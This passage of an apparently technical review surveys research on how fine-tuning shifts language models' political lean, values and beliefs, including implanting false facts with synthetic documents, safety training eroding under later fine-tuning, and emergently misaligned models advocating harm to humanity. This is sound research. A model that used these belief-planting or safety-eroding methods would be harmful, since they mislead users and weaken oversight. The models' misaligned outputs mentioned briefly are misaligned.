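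The models differed in numerical precision as well as family and size. Brazilek and Dunn trained Llama with 32-bit numbers and Mistral with a 16-bit format to save memory. The 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so it can round away small updates to the weights. A cleaner test would compare two sizes of Llama at the same precision. It would also train models on passages unrelated to animals, to measure how much of the stance any training erodes.

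### Political lean from economics and music

It is also hard to separate the effect of the content from general drift in political fine-tunes. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one version of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both versions' political answers moved well away from the original model's, but usually in similar ways and with no clear lean.

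Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) included a control for this in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They had Claude Opus 4 answer 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced perspective, in dry academic prose that names no parties or politicians. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model, and the open-weight Gemma-3 12B on each set of answers, and asked the fine-tuned models about subjects such as criminal justice, health and history before 1900. A judge model scored each answer's political lean from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

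In a separate test, the models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer, which needed no judge. In both tests, a negative shift is a move to the right:

| Economics data | GPT-4.1, free text | Gemma-3 12B, free text | GPT-4.1, forced choice | Gemma-3 12B, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.186 | −0.039 | −0.27 | −0.179 |
| Left-leaning | +0.168 | +0.087 | +0.16 | +0.069 |
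| Balanced | −0.05 | −0.060 | −0.10 | −0.065 |

In free text, the right-leaning and left-leaning versions of Gemma were 0.126 apart, about a third of the distance for GPT-4.1. The right-leaning data moved Gemma to the right, but the balanced data, used as a control, moved it further right. Compared with that control, only the left-leaning data had the intended effect on Gemma's free text.

The results differ on forced-choice questions, where the right-leaning data moved Gemma more than twice as far as the left-leaning data. The two tests differ even more for a dataset of 100 conversations about music in which the assistant prefers country. Training on it barely changed Gemma's free text (−0.038) but cut Gemma's share of left-coded choices from 39% to 12%. The same conversations shifted GPT-4.1's free text by about −0.22. Whether Gemma is fairly resistant or highly malleable therefore depends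 on the test.

The forced-choice figures for Gemma may be too high. GPT-4.1 tended to pick the first option, and right-leaning training strengthened that bias. Its rightward shift was 0.38 when the right-coded option always came first, but 0.27 when averaged over both orders. Graham and colleagues report that average only for GPT-4.1.

Averages across topics can also hide large shifts. After Gemma was trained on answers by a snobbish lover of classical music, its average political lean changed by just 0.013. But it moved left by 0.14 on the environment and 0.10 on criminal justice, and right by 0.08 on cultural taste. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model picks up a persona from the data, in this case a music professor, whose views are not consistently left-wing or right-wing.

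The training recipes differed too. GPT-4.1 went through the economics data four times with one example per update, for 800 updates. Gemma went through it eight times with 16 examples per update, for 100 updates. Gemma's leftward shift was also still growing with adapter size, rising from 0.060 to 0.087 when Graham and colleagues doubled the LoRA rank from 32 to 64. Some of Gemma's apparent resistance may therefore come from lighter training.

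Comparing fine-tuning with prompting gives more direct evidence about the prior. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into GPT-4.1's system prompt. The left-leaning examples produced nearly four fifths of the shift that fine-tuning did. The right-leaning examples produced almost none of the fine-tuning shift outside economics, and on criminal justice they moved the model slightly to the left. This suggests that left-leaning answers were already close to what GPT-4.1 would write.

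Fine-tuning on 200 examples moved GPT-4.1 about equally far in both directions, even though the right-leaning prompt had not worked. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning version kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original in all ten subject areas, while the right-leaning version differed significantly in only two. A prior may thus have little effect on how far a model moves under concentrated training and more effect on how much of the shift remains when other data is mixed in.

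### Survey answers and conduct in dilemmas

In most of these comparisons, a small shift could mean that the model never learned the training data. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Survey-to-Behavior*, can rule this out because they measured learning and conduct separately. They wrote 594 statements expressing 20 human values, such as achievement, tradition and personal security, and asked each model to rate, from 1 to 6, how much each statement motivates its actions. Then they fine-tuned the model with LoRA to rate the statements for one value low and give the rest their usual ratings. As a control, they trained another copy on the model's original ratings.

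To test whether the models' behaviour also changed, the researchers collected posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a real conflict. For each post, GPT-4o labelled the main value at stake and the verdict that someone weakly committed to that value would give. The shift is the increase, in percentage points, in the model's probability of giving that verdict.

| Model | Average fall in survey rating | Average shift in dilemmas | Personal security, survey | Personal security, dilemmas | Concern for all people, survey | Concern for all people, dilemmas |
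|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.24 | 11.4 | 1.32 | 34.4 | 1.24 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.03 | 2.9 | 1.80 | 5.3 | 1.32 | 5.2 |
| Falcon3-7B | 1.87 | 0.9 | 2.23 | −6.4 | 1.23 | 6.1 |

All three models learned the new ratings about equally well when tested on statements they had not seen in training, but their behavior changed by very different amounts. On personal security, Falcon's rating fell furthest, yet its verdicts moved in the wrong direction. The models are similar in size and learned similar amounts, so neither size nor a failed adapter can explain the difference in behavior. Falcon resisted in the sense that it learned the new survey answers, but they generalized poorly to its behavior.

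Some of the failures have a simpler cause, a mismatch between the training statements and the Reddit posts. Training Qwen to care less about interpersonal conformity moved its verdicts 7.2 points in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues found that their training statements for this value were mostly about politeness, such as saying please and thank you, while the Reddit posts were about boundaries and difficult relationships.

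They also tested the models in 134 text-based adventure games, this time after training them to change several values at once. The games record how much a player seeks power, breaks moral rules and harms other characters, with 100 as the average score for random play. Before this training, Qwen scored 193.5 for harm to others, against 96.4 for Llama and 94.7 for Falcon. Training on a set of ratings meant to reduce power-seeking lowered Qwen's harm score to 102.0 and its power-seeking score from 128.3 to 102.2, while the other two models hardly changed. However, Qwen's harm score had much further to fall, and it ended close to the other models' starting scores.

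When Nie and colleagues raised the value placed on power and lowered that placed on rules, Llama changed instead, with its score for moral violations rising from 88.5 to 99.3 while Qwen's fell slightly. Llama and Qwen each changed most where their starting scores left room to change. Falcon started with nearly the same scores as Llama but changed little under either set of ratings, so lack of room cannot explain its resistance.

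Stated preferences may affect a model's behavior more easily than facts do. A model can learn that factory farms are cruel without becoming more likely to act on it. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* also trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the sentiment of the models' answers to direct questions on those subjects, but did not affect their behavior on downstream tasks or their answers to loosely related questions.

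### False facts and prior plausibility

Slocum and colleagues had more success in changing conduct with synthetic documents, on tasks where the implanted fact itself was relevant. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They trained it on 24 false claims, one at a time, and sorted the claims by how plausible they were beforehand:

| Class | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
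|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of recent events |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |

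Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents in which bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, then had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test how robust the belief was, they told the model that its recent training had contained something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Belief in the false claims mostly survived these tests, except when the claims were egregious.

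*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained this way may still be playing a role. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by telling a copy without the fine-tuning to pretend that the claim was true. The copy passed the direct questions but did poorly when asked to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned model kept its belief.

Measurements inside the models again depended on how plausible the claims were. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to tell them apart. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The post *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that training on false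 facts makes it harder in general for a linear probe to separate true statements from false ones, which suggests caution in reading these results. Slocum and colleagues partly guard against this by checking that their probes still recognise true statements on subjects left out of the probes' training.

The best evidence for the influence of a prior comes from multiple-choice questions given to the model before training, which measured the probability it assigned to the false option. On most tests, that probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief after training. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted belief much less well, so its probabilities reflect the relevant prior better than its stated opinions do.

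This result explains why one model absorbs some claims and resists others, but not yet why two models differ on the same claim. To explain that, someone would have to measure how much probability several models give the false option and check whether those that give it less also end up believing it less.

Slocum and colleagues also varied the documents. They began with a poor set, full of contradictions, vague statements and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude improve one property at a time. Making the documents consistent with the imagined world and having them state the claim directly greatly increased belief. Making them realistic helped much less, and it made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. A notice at the top of each document saying that its contents were false reduced belief only in egregious claims. In this setting, belief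 depended on how often the documents repeated the claim consistently and directly, and hardly at all on how credible the source seemed.

A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about the claim as well as one trained on 40,000 diverse documents, but it was worse at using the claim elsewhere. A narrow dataset can therefore make a model seem to resist a belief when it has learned the claim in only one form.

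The amount of training needed also depended on the claim. Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more. Brazilek and Dunn's 100 passages total only about 3,500 tokens, so their study provides little evidence of how Mistral would respond to a dataset this large. After a single pass through the documents, a rank-1 adapter implanted beliefs far less well than a rank-64 one, but it performed strongly after ten passes.

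To compare models, Slocum and colleagues implanted six of the claims in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, belief in the claims stayed level or rose with model size. On two of the harder tests, Gemma and Qwen 3 (with its reasoning mode off) scored about 20% lower. Otherwise, models of similar size differed little between families. Llama 3 70B absorbed the claims best, but the researchers had developed their method on that model. They say they cannot tell whether Llama is easier to change or the method suits it better.

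Work on ordinary knowledge supports the finding on size. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* reports that larger models retained more of the facts taught by fine-tuning, across several architectures. Retention also depended on the training task, with models keeping 48% of the facts after tasks that require comprehension, such as question answering, and 17% after translating text that contained the same facts. In experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, *From Style to Facts* found that knowledge generalised much better from questions and answers than from articles. Slocum and colleagues did not find that advantage, and their synthetic conversations worked as well as documents only when the model also trained on the user's side of the conversation.

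### Training models to hold their beliefs under pressure

Fine-tuning can also be used to protect beliefs a model already has. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hate speech, then tried to persuade them to change their answers. GPT-4o wrote the persuasive messages, which used repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each of four messages, the researchers asked the question again in a separate prompt. A model's robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which it gave up a correct answer.

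For each model, they then collected 500 cases in which persuasion had led it to abandon a correct answer. They fine-tuned the model on 400 of them to identify the persuasive tactic and keep its answer, and tested it on the other 100. They also tried instructing the model to maintain correct answers, without fine-tuning it.

The headline scores average over seven versions of the persuasion, some with added tactics such as an appeal to authority. However, they tested the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-72B on only the plain version, without added tactics. The last two columns compare all the models on that version, averaging the paper's detailed scores over the three subjects:

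| Model | Untrained | With instruction | Fine-tuned | Plain version, untrained | Plain version, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 63.1 | 97.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 72.1 | 79.3 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33.1 | 59.5 | 63.1 | 40.2 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 35.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9.1 | 24.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13.1 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 13.2 | 14.2 |

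The plain version is also the safer comparison because some of the headline scores for untrained models do not match the detailed ones. Mistral's detailed scores average 49.4 over all seven versions, but its headline score in the table is 35.7.

On either measure, Qwen 2.5-72B gained far more from the training than Qwen 2.5-7B. Because the two belong to the same family, this is better evidence about size than the comparison of Llama 3.2 1B with Mistral 7B, and it supports the opposite conclusion. However, Qwen 2.5-72B's robustness rose from 21.0 to 87.8 on hate speech but fell from 71.5 to 58.3 on general knowledge. An instruction alone achieved most of the improvement in its headline score.

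The Llama models show no such advantage for size. Llama 3.3-70B gained one point on the plain version and Llama 3.2-3B gained about seven, but with 100 test cases neither gain is clearly different from zero. Llama 3.3-70B could hold its answers better when instructed to, scoring 39.2, but the 400 examples did not make that behaviour its default. Huang and colleagues suggest that differences in post-training may be the cause, or that their method, a memory-saving form of LoRA, may adapt some architectures less efficiently.

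Llama 3.3-70B is hard to classify as generally malleable or resistant. It readily absorbed false facts from 40,000 documents and ranked second of eight models for susceptibility to harmful data in EMERGE. But fine-tuning on 400 examples of standing firm barely changed it, and it still gave up most of its correct answers within four messages.

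## The theory that models spring back to their pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model tends to keep the distribution of text it learned in pretraining, and that further fine-tuning tends to return it there. They call this elasticity. If they are right, a model should be hard to move away from its pretraining, which they call resistance, and quick and easy to move back, which they call rebound. The same model could therefore look resistant or malleable, depending on the direction of the training.

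Ji and colleagues formally define a model as elastic if some simple operation, using far less data than the original fine-tuning, brings it back to within a fixed distance of its state before fine-tuning. They call this return inverse alignment. They published the final version of the paper at the ACL conference in July 2025, and later work on why safeguards fail often starts from it.

### Training as compression

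A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives a token probability p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for it, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Apart from the base of the logarithm, the total number of bits for a text is the loss that pretraining and SFT minimise. Training a model on several datasets therefore amounts to finding one code for all of them.

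Ji and colleagues simplify the texts to strings of 0s and 1s and arrange each dataset as a tree. Every path from the root spells out one text, and its weight is that text's share of the dataset. They assume that a model reproduces the top d layers of the tree perfectly and nothing below them, and that d grows with model size. The compression rate γ of a dataset is the length of its compressed text divided by the original length. To compare datasets, they normalise it with log M, the code length if all M endings of the shortened tree were equally likely:

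normalised compression rate = γ − log M

A lower value means better compression. This version of the formula comes from Peking University's project page for the paper. The paper itself has log M − γ, which would make lower values mean worse compression, yet it still describes lower values as better.

### The theorem

Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ a small amount of later training data, which Ji and colleagues call a perturbation. Two ratios describe their sizes: k = |D₁| / |D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃| / |D₂|, which is close to zero. The theorem assumes that the model learns the average of the three distributions, weighted by size:

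p = (k·p₁ + p₂ + l·p₃) / (k + 1 + l)

It then relates the normalised compression rates of D₁ and D₂ as the perturbation grows:

dγ₂/dl = Θ( k · dγ₁/dl )

The symbol Θ means "of the same order as". If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data changes roughly a million times as fast as compression of the pretraining data.

To prove this, Ji and colleagues substitute the weighted average into the code length, differentiate with respect to l and average over the endings of the tree. They assume that the datasets are independent and that the weights in each follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few texts carry much of the weight. For large k, the rate for the alignment data changes in proportion to 1/k and the rate for the pretraining data in proportion to 1/k², so the ratio of the first change to the second is proportional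 to k.

A shorter argument gives the same factor without the Pareto assumption. Write C₁ and C₂ for the average loss on the pretraining and alignment data. Before the perturbation, the weighted average is the distribution that minimises the total loss, |D₁|·C₁ + |D₂|·C₂. At a minimum, a tiny change leaves the total the same to first order, so

|D₁|·ΔC₁ + |D₂|·ΔC₂ = 0, and therefore ΔC₂ = −k·ΔC₁

A tiny gain on every pretraining text can thus balance a large loss on the few alignment texts. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, with dataset size corresponding to stiffness. The same force stretches the softer spring, which represents the smaller dataset, further.

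Because of the minus sign, compression of one dataset must improve, to first order, if compression of the other worsens. The paper wrongly concludes that both get worse because its proof drops a term for the pretraining data that is as large as the one it keeps. The version on the project page correctly has compression improving for the pretraining data and worsening for the alignment data, but it needs an extra assumption that the pretraining data already contains text like the alignment data and text like the perturbation. The perturbation then reinforces what the model learned from part of the pretraining data and weakens what it learned from the alignment data.

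The result reverses if the three datasets are unrelated. In that case, the same algebra implies that the new text makes the alignment data slightly easier to compress, because it makes the pretraining data less dominant. A large corpus therefore pulls a model back only if the new text resembles the pretraining data more than it resembles the alignment data.

### A ratio of one million

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 10 million, so k is 1,000,000. Suppose further training lowers the average loss on the pretraining text by 0.0000001 per token, a change too small to notice. By the equation above, the loss on the fine-tuning text rises by 0.1. Each token of a fine-tuned answer becomes about 10% less probable, and a 50-token answer becomes about 150 times less probable.

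This ratio compares two datasets within one model. It does not rank models or give the number of examples needed to undo the fine-tuning. If the developer had pretrained on 100 trillion tokens, k would be ten times larger, but according to the formula in the proof, the same perturbation would change the alignment data's rate only a tenth as much, because a larger corpus dilutes every small dataset, including the perturbation. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect models with more pretraining to rebound faster.

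The theorem also describes a model trained on all the data at once. In such a model, the 10 million fine-tuning tokens would contribute one part in a million to the predictions, too little to notice. Real fine-tuning comes last and usually includes no pretraining text, which is why it can change nearly every answer. It also moves the model away from the minimum of the total loss, so the equation no longer strictly applies. The theorem is better read as an analogy for fine-tuning than as a proof about it, and the case for elasticity rests mainly on experiments.

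### Training backwards and forwards

To test whether models resist leaving their pretraining distribution, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on general instructions (Alpaca), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and safety data (BeaverTails). They split each dataset into three equal parts, saved a checkpoint after each part and had the checkpoints answer new prompts. They then trained an earlier checkpoint on a later one's answers (forward alignment) and the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers (inverse alignment). If models do resist, inverse alignment should have the lower training loss.

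It did in all 27 comparisons. These are the losses for the first and third checkpoints, which are the furthest apart:

| Dataset | Model | Inverse loss | Forward loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Llama 2 7B | 0.1666 | 0.2346 | 0.0680 |
| Alpaca | Llama 2 13B | 0.1835 | 0.2345 | 0.0510 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 0.2341 | 0.2589 | 0.0248 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B | 0.2011 | 0.2542 | 0.0531 |
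| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 13B | 0.1825 | 0.2429 | 0.0604 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.2393 | 0.2898 | 0.0505 |
| BeaverTails | Llama 2 7B | 0.2845 | 0.2883 | 0.0038 |
| BeaverTails | Llama 2 13B | 0.2464 | 0.2606 | 0.0142 |
| BeaverTails | Llama 3 8B | 0.2277 | 0.2709 | 0.0432 |

Across all pairs of checkpoints, the difference averages 0.039 for Alpaca, 0.025 for TruthfulQA and 0.014 for BeaverTails, so it is smallest for the data most related to values. On BeaverTails, the average is 0.030 for Llama 3 8B but only about 0.005 for each Llama 2 model. There is no such gap between the models on the other two datasets.

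Lower training loss is only indirect evidence of resistance. A model's expected loss on a text cannot fall below the text's unpredictability, so if the earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers, inverse alignment would have the lower loss even in a model with no tendency to return to its earlier state. The later checkpoint had also already passed through the earlier one's state, and it may be easier for a model to return to a recent state, whatever its pretraining. A better test would match the two sets of answers for predictability and count how many training steps each checkpoint needs to reach the other's behaviour.

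### Training towards a behaviour and then against it

In the rebound experiment, which measured behaviour directly, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. In one task, the models continued film reviews from their first few words, and a classifier measured the share of positive continuations. In the other, the models answered BeaverTails prompts, and a separate model scored the safety of the answers.

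The models with the most positive training started with the best scores but declined fastest and ended up with worse scores than models with less of it. After the initial fall, the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the models being close to their pretraining distribution by then, where they resist further change.

Ordinary training could also produce the fast initial fall. A model trained on many positive reviews gives negative ones a low probability, so each negative review produces a large update. But this alone would not push the model's score below that of a model that started lower, so the crossing is better evidence of rebound than the speed of the fall.

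Rebound grew with model size across models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with the amount of pretraining, both from 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens and from 2 to 3 trillion. In each case, the scores fell faster at first and then more slowly. Ji and colleagues found the same trends on the film reviews when they used DPO for the second stage. Rebound also grew with size when they trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model rebounded too. According to Peking University's project page, the effect persists with two other preference methods, KTO and SimPO.

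These trends do not settle whether elasticity is the cause. Larger models may learn more from each example in both stages. A faster fall is also predicted by a rival theory, that longer pretraining makes a model easier to disturb in any direction. The first stage of training could distinguish the two theories. Elasticity predicts that the same 1,000 positive examples should move a model less after 3 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 2 trillion, while the rival theory predicts that they should move it more.

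### Text distributions and values

Elasticity concerns the probability a model gives to text, and the model's values are only one influence on that probability. Answers can move closer to the pretraining distribution by becoming shorter, blunter or more like web pages, while the opinions in them stay the same. A model can also change its stance on one question with almost no effect on its average loss over trillions of tokens.

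The theory predicts resistance only when the new value conflicts with the pretraining data. Slocum and colleagues found that plausible false claims are easier to implant than implausible ones, which fits this prediction well. The finding is evidence for a pretraining prior in general, but it does not show that a model returns to its prior under unrelated training, or that the size of the corpus determines how strongly it does so.

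Other results in released models are harder to reconcile with elasticity. Training on Brazilek and Dunn's passages usually weakened Llama 3.2 1B's pro-welfare preference, even though the preference came from pretraining and the base model had no earlier fine-tuning to lose. Slocum and colleagues found that larger models absorbed false beliefs at least as well as smaller ones, whereas Ji and colleagues expect elasticity to increase with size. Emergent misalignment is ambiguous evidence. Harmful fine-tuning may remove a thin layer of safety training, as elasticity suggests, but some of the resulting models advocate eradicating humanity, which a return to average web text doesn't fully explain.

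Elasticity predicts that an assistant with safety training will change easily when fine-tuned on harmful data that resembles parts of its pretraining, but will resist good values that its pretraining data seldom expresses. It also predicts that the model will tend to lose values it learned in a small midtraining stage. EMERGE compares models using only harmful data, so it cannot show whether the same models would be slow to learn good values.

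### Rebound without a pull towards pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound from the mathematics of SFT, with no term for the size of the pretraining corpus. They divide a model's possible answers into aligned and non-aligned ones and track the probability of an aligned answer, here written a. Every training step changes a through a driving force, which depends on the training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current output. In the simplest case, where learning one token does not affect the others, the rebound force is

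−a·c⁺ + (1 − a)·c⁻

Here c⁺ is the concentration of the aligned answers, the sum of their squared token probabilities, and c⁻ is the same measure for the non-aligned answers. Concentration is 1 if the model always picks the same token and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten. Suppose a model gives aligned answers 90% of the time and c⁻ is 0.1. The rebound force is −0.44 if its aligned answers are narrow (c⁺ = 0.5) and −0.08 if they are as varied as the non-aligned ones (c⁺ = 0.1). A model that has learned a single stock refusal should therefore stop refusing more easily than one that has learned to refuse in many ways.

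Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with four sets of safe answers to the same harmful prompts. The narrowest set repeated one refusal sentence, and the most varied had answers in ten styles. The models trained on varied answers became safer. When compared from the same level of safety, they also lost it more slowly in the second stage of training, even when that stage used ordinary Alpaca instructions, which contain no arguments for unsafe behaviour. The original elasticity theory, which is based only on the amount of data, does not predict this difference.

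They also found that rebound works in both directions. Safe models quickly returned to their starting level under unsafe training, and misaligned models did so within a few steps of benign training. This happened regardless of how long the first stage had lasted.

However, the return was incomplete. Huang and colleagues took copies of Gemma 2 2B whose behaviour had returned to its starting level and measured the probability they gave to the first-stage training text. In one run on BeaverTails, the average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the base model, −1.152 in a copy with 128 steps of safety training and −1.041 in a copy with 1,024. On average, tokens were about 40% more probable after the longer training than in the base model. Some of this increase may come from the second stage, which the base model also lacked, but the difference between 128 and 1,024 steps suggests that some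 effect of the first stage remained. Copies with more first-stage training also relearned the original behaviour faster.

A pull towards pretraining alone does not explain this trace. The result also suggests another reason released models differ. Two models may give the same answers before fine-tuning, but one may shift faster because its developer trained it on similar data and later trained the behaviour away. Researchers rarely know enough about a model's post-training to rule this out.

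Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in models of this size, so they tested only whether behaviour followed the predicted patterns. Their derivation also assumes that the way training on one text affects another stays fairly stable, which may not hold in long runs.

### Which examples cause the most reversion

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply elasticity to individual training examples. They measure each example's gradient norm, which indicates how much training on it would change the model's weights. They hypothesize that the safety-trained model's answers differ most from the target on examples with large gradients, and that training on these examples therefore undoes the safety training.

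They fine-tuned two assistants on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a harmless set of instructions, choosing those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median or a random sample. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, and how far the model's output distribution was from those of the pretrained model and the original assistant:

| Model | Examples | Successful attacks | Distance from pretrained model | Distance from original assistant |
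|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Large gradient | 18.4% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 12.7% | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Median gradient | 5.8% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradient | 15.1% | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 9.8% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Median gradient | 4.9% | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Before this training, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time on Qwen and 3.2% on Llama. Training on large-gradient examples damaged safety the most and left both models closest to their pretrained versions, as the elasticity theory predicts.

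But the large gradients came from short answers, not from a conflict of values. In the 10,000 Dolly examples that Bach and colleagues examined, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the group with the largest gradients, 54.6 in the middle group and 201.7 in the group with the smallest. Many of the large-gradient examples were classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. An assistant that normally writes at length gives short answers a low probability. Training on them shifts it towards a different format, and it loses some of its safety behaviour in the process. The distances in the table may partly reflect this change of format.

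Bach and colleagues also looked for reversion in the weights by comparing each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones. In parts of the final layer, larger gradients matched this direction slightly better, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41, but Llama's final layer as a whole showed no such pattern. The sign is also a problem, because training moves weights against the gradient. Under the paper's definitions, a positive match therefore means that an example pushes those weights away from their pretrained values. The output distances support the theory, but the weight comparison does not.

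In a longer test, three assistants were each fine-tuned on Dolly, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in sequence. Averaged over the four stages, attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 36.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 16.6% on Qwen3-4B. Training only on the fifth of examples closest to the median gradient lowered these rates to 18.3%, 10.2% and 6.0%. Training on a random fifth lowered them only to 31.9%, 31.1% and 11.8%, so the benefit did not come merely from using less data. Removing the examples that cause the most reversion therefore protected each model, but it did not explain the difference between them, since Llama-3.1-8B remained about three times as vulnerable as Qwen3-4B.

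## Learning rate and length of pretraining

Most comparisons of released models train all of them at the same learning rate. This can make the comparison unfair, because an update that hardly affects one model can badly damage another. The loss rises more steeply around some models' weights than around others'.

### One learning rate, two curvatures

A model's sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of its loss, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. If a model has a single weight w and the loss ½hw², the curvature is h and the best value of w is 0. The slope at w is hw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)·w.

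Suppose two such models start at w = 1 and train at a rate of 0.1:

| Curvature h | Each step multiplies w by | w after one, two and three steps | Loss at the start | Loss after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| 25 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 | 12.5 | 142 |

The flatter model settles, while the sharper one overshoots by more each time. Training is stable only if the curvature is below 2/η, which is 20 here. At a learning rate of 0.02, the sharper model would halve w at every step, as the flatter one does at 0.1. In this example, treating the two models equally therefore means using the same product of learning rate and curvature for both. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so the threshold is only a rough guide for those models.

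Curvature also affects how much an update damages what a model already does. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this approximation for small updates:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × (curvature in that direction)

If two models each move a distance of 0.1, and their curvatures in that direction are 5 and 25, their losses rise by 0.025 and 0.125.

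A model can fit new data by keeping the features it learned in pretraining (the patterns it detects in text) and changing only how it uses them, or by building new features and overwriting old ones. Training steps that are large for the local curvature of the loss favour overwriting. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) shows this in a toy network that starts with one set of features and then learns a task that needs an overlapping set. Small and large steps both fit the new task almost perfectly, but large steps erase many of the old features that the task doesn't need.

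### Longer pretraining, worse fine-tunes

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned six pretraining checkpoints from each of three open models. The checkpoints covered 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining for OLMo-1B, 0.08 to 3.9 trillion for OLMo-2-7B, and 0.12 to 1.3 trillion for LLM360-Amber, which also has 7 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

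Past some point, more pretraining produces a worse model after fine-tuning, which Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. OLMo-1B kept improving throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of assistant conversations, its 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than its 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and 2% lower on ARC, a test of science questions. Its overall performance matched that of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

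"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" calls the effect "catastrophic", which is a strong word for a decline of two or three per cent, and did not find it in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may just start to decline later. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens has seen about 430 per parameter. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion, has seen about 1,900. It is still a guess that this ratio is what matters.

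The public checkpoints are also imperfect evidence, because the learning rate was falling while the tokens accumulated. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, on ordinary web pages. The more tokens a model had trained on, the more the same noise raised its perplexity. Random noise contains no new data, so a conflict between new data and old cannot have caused this damage.

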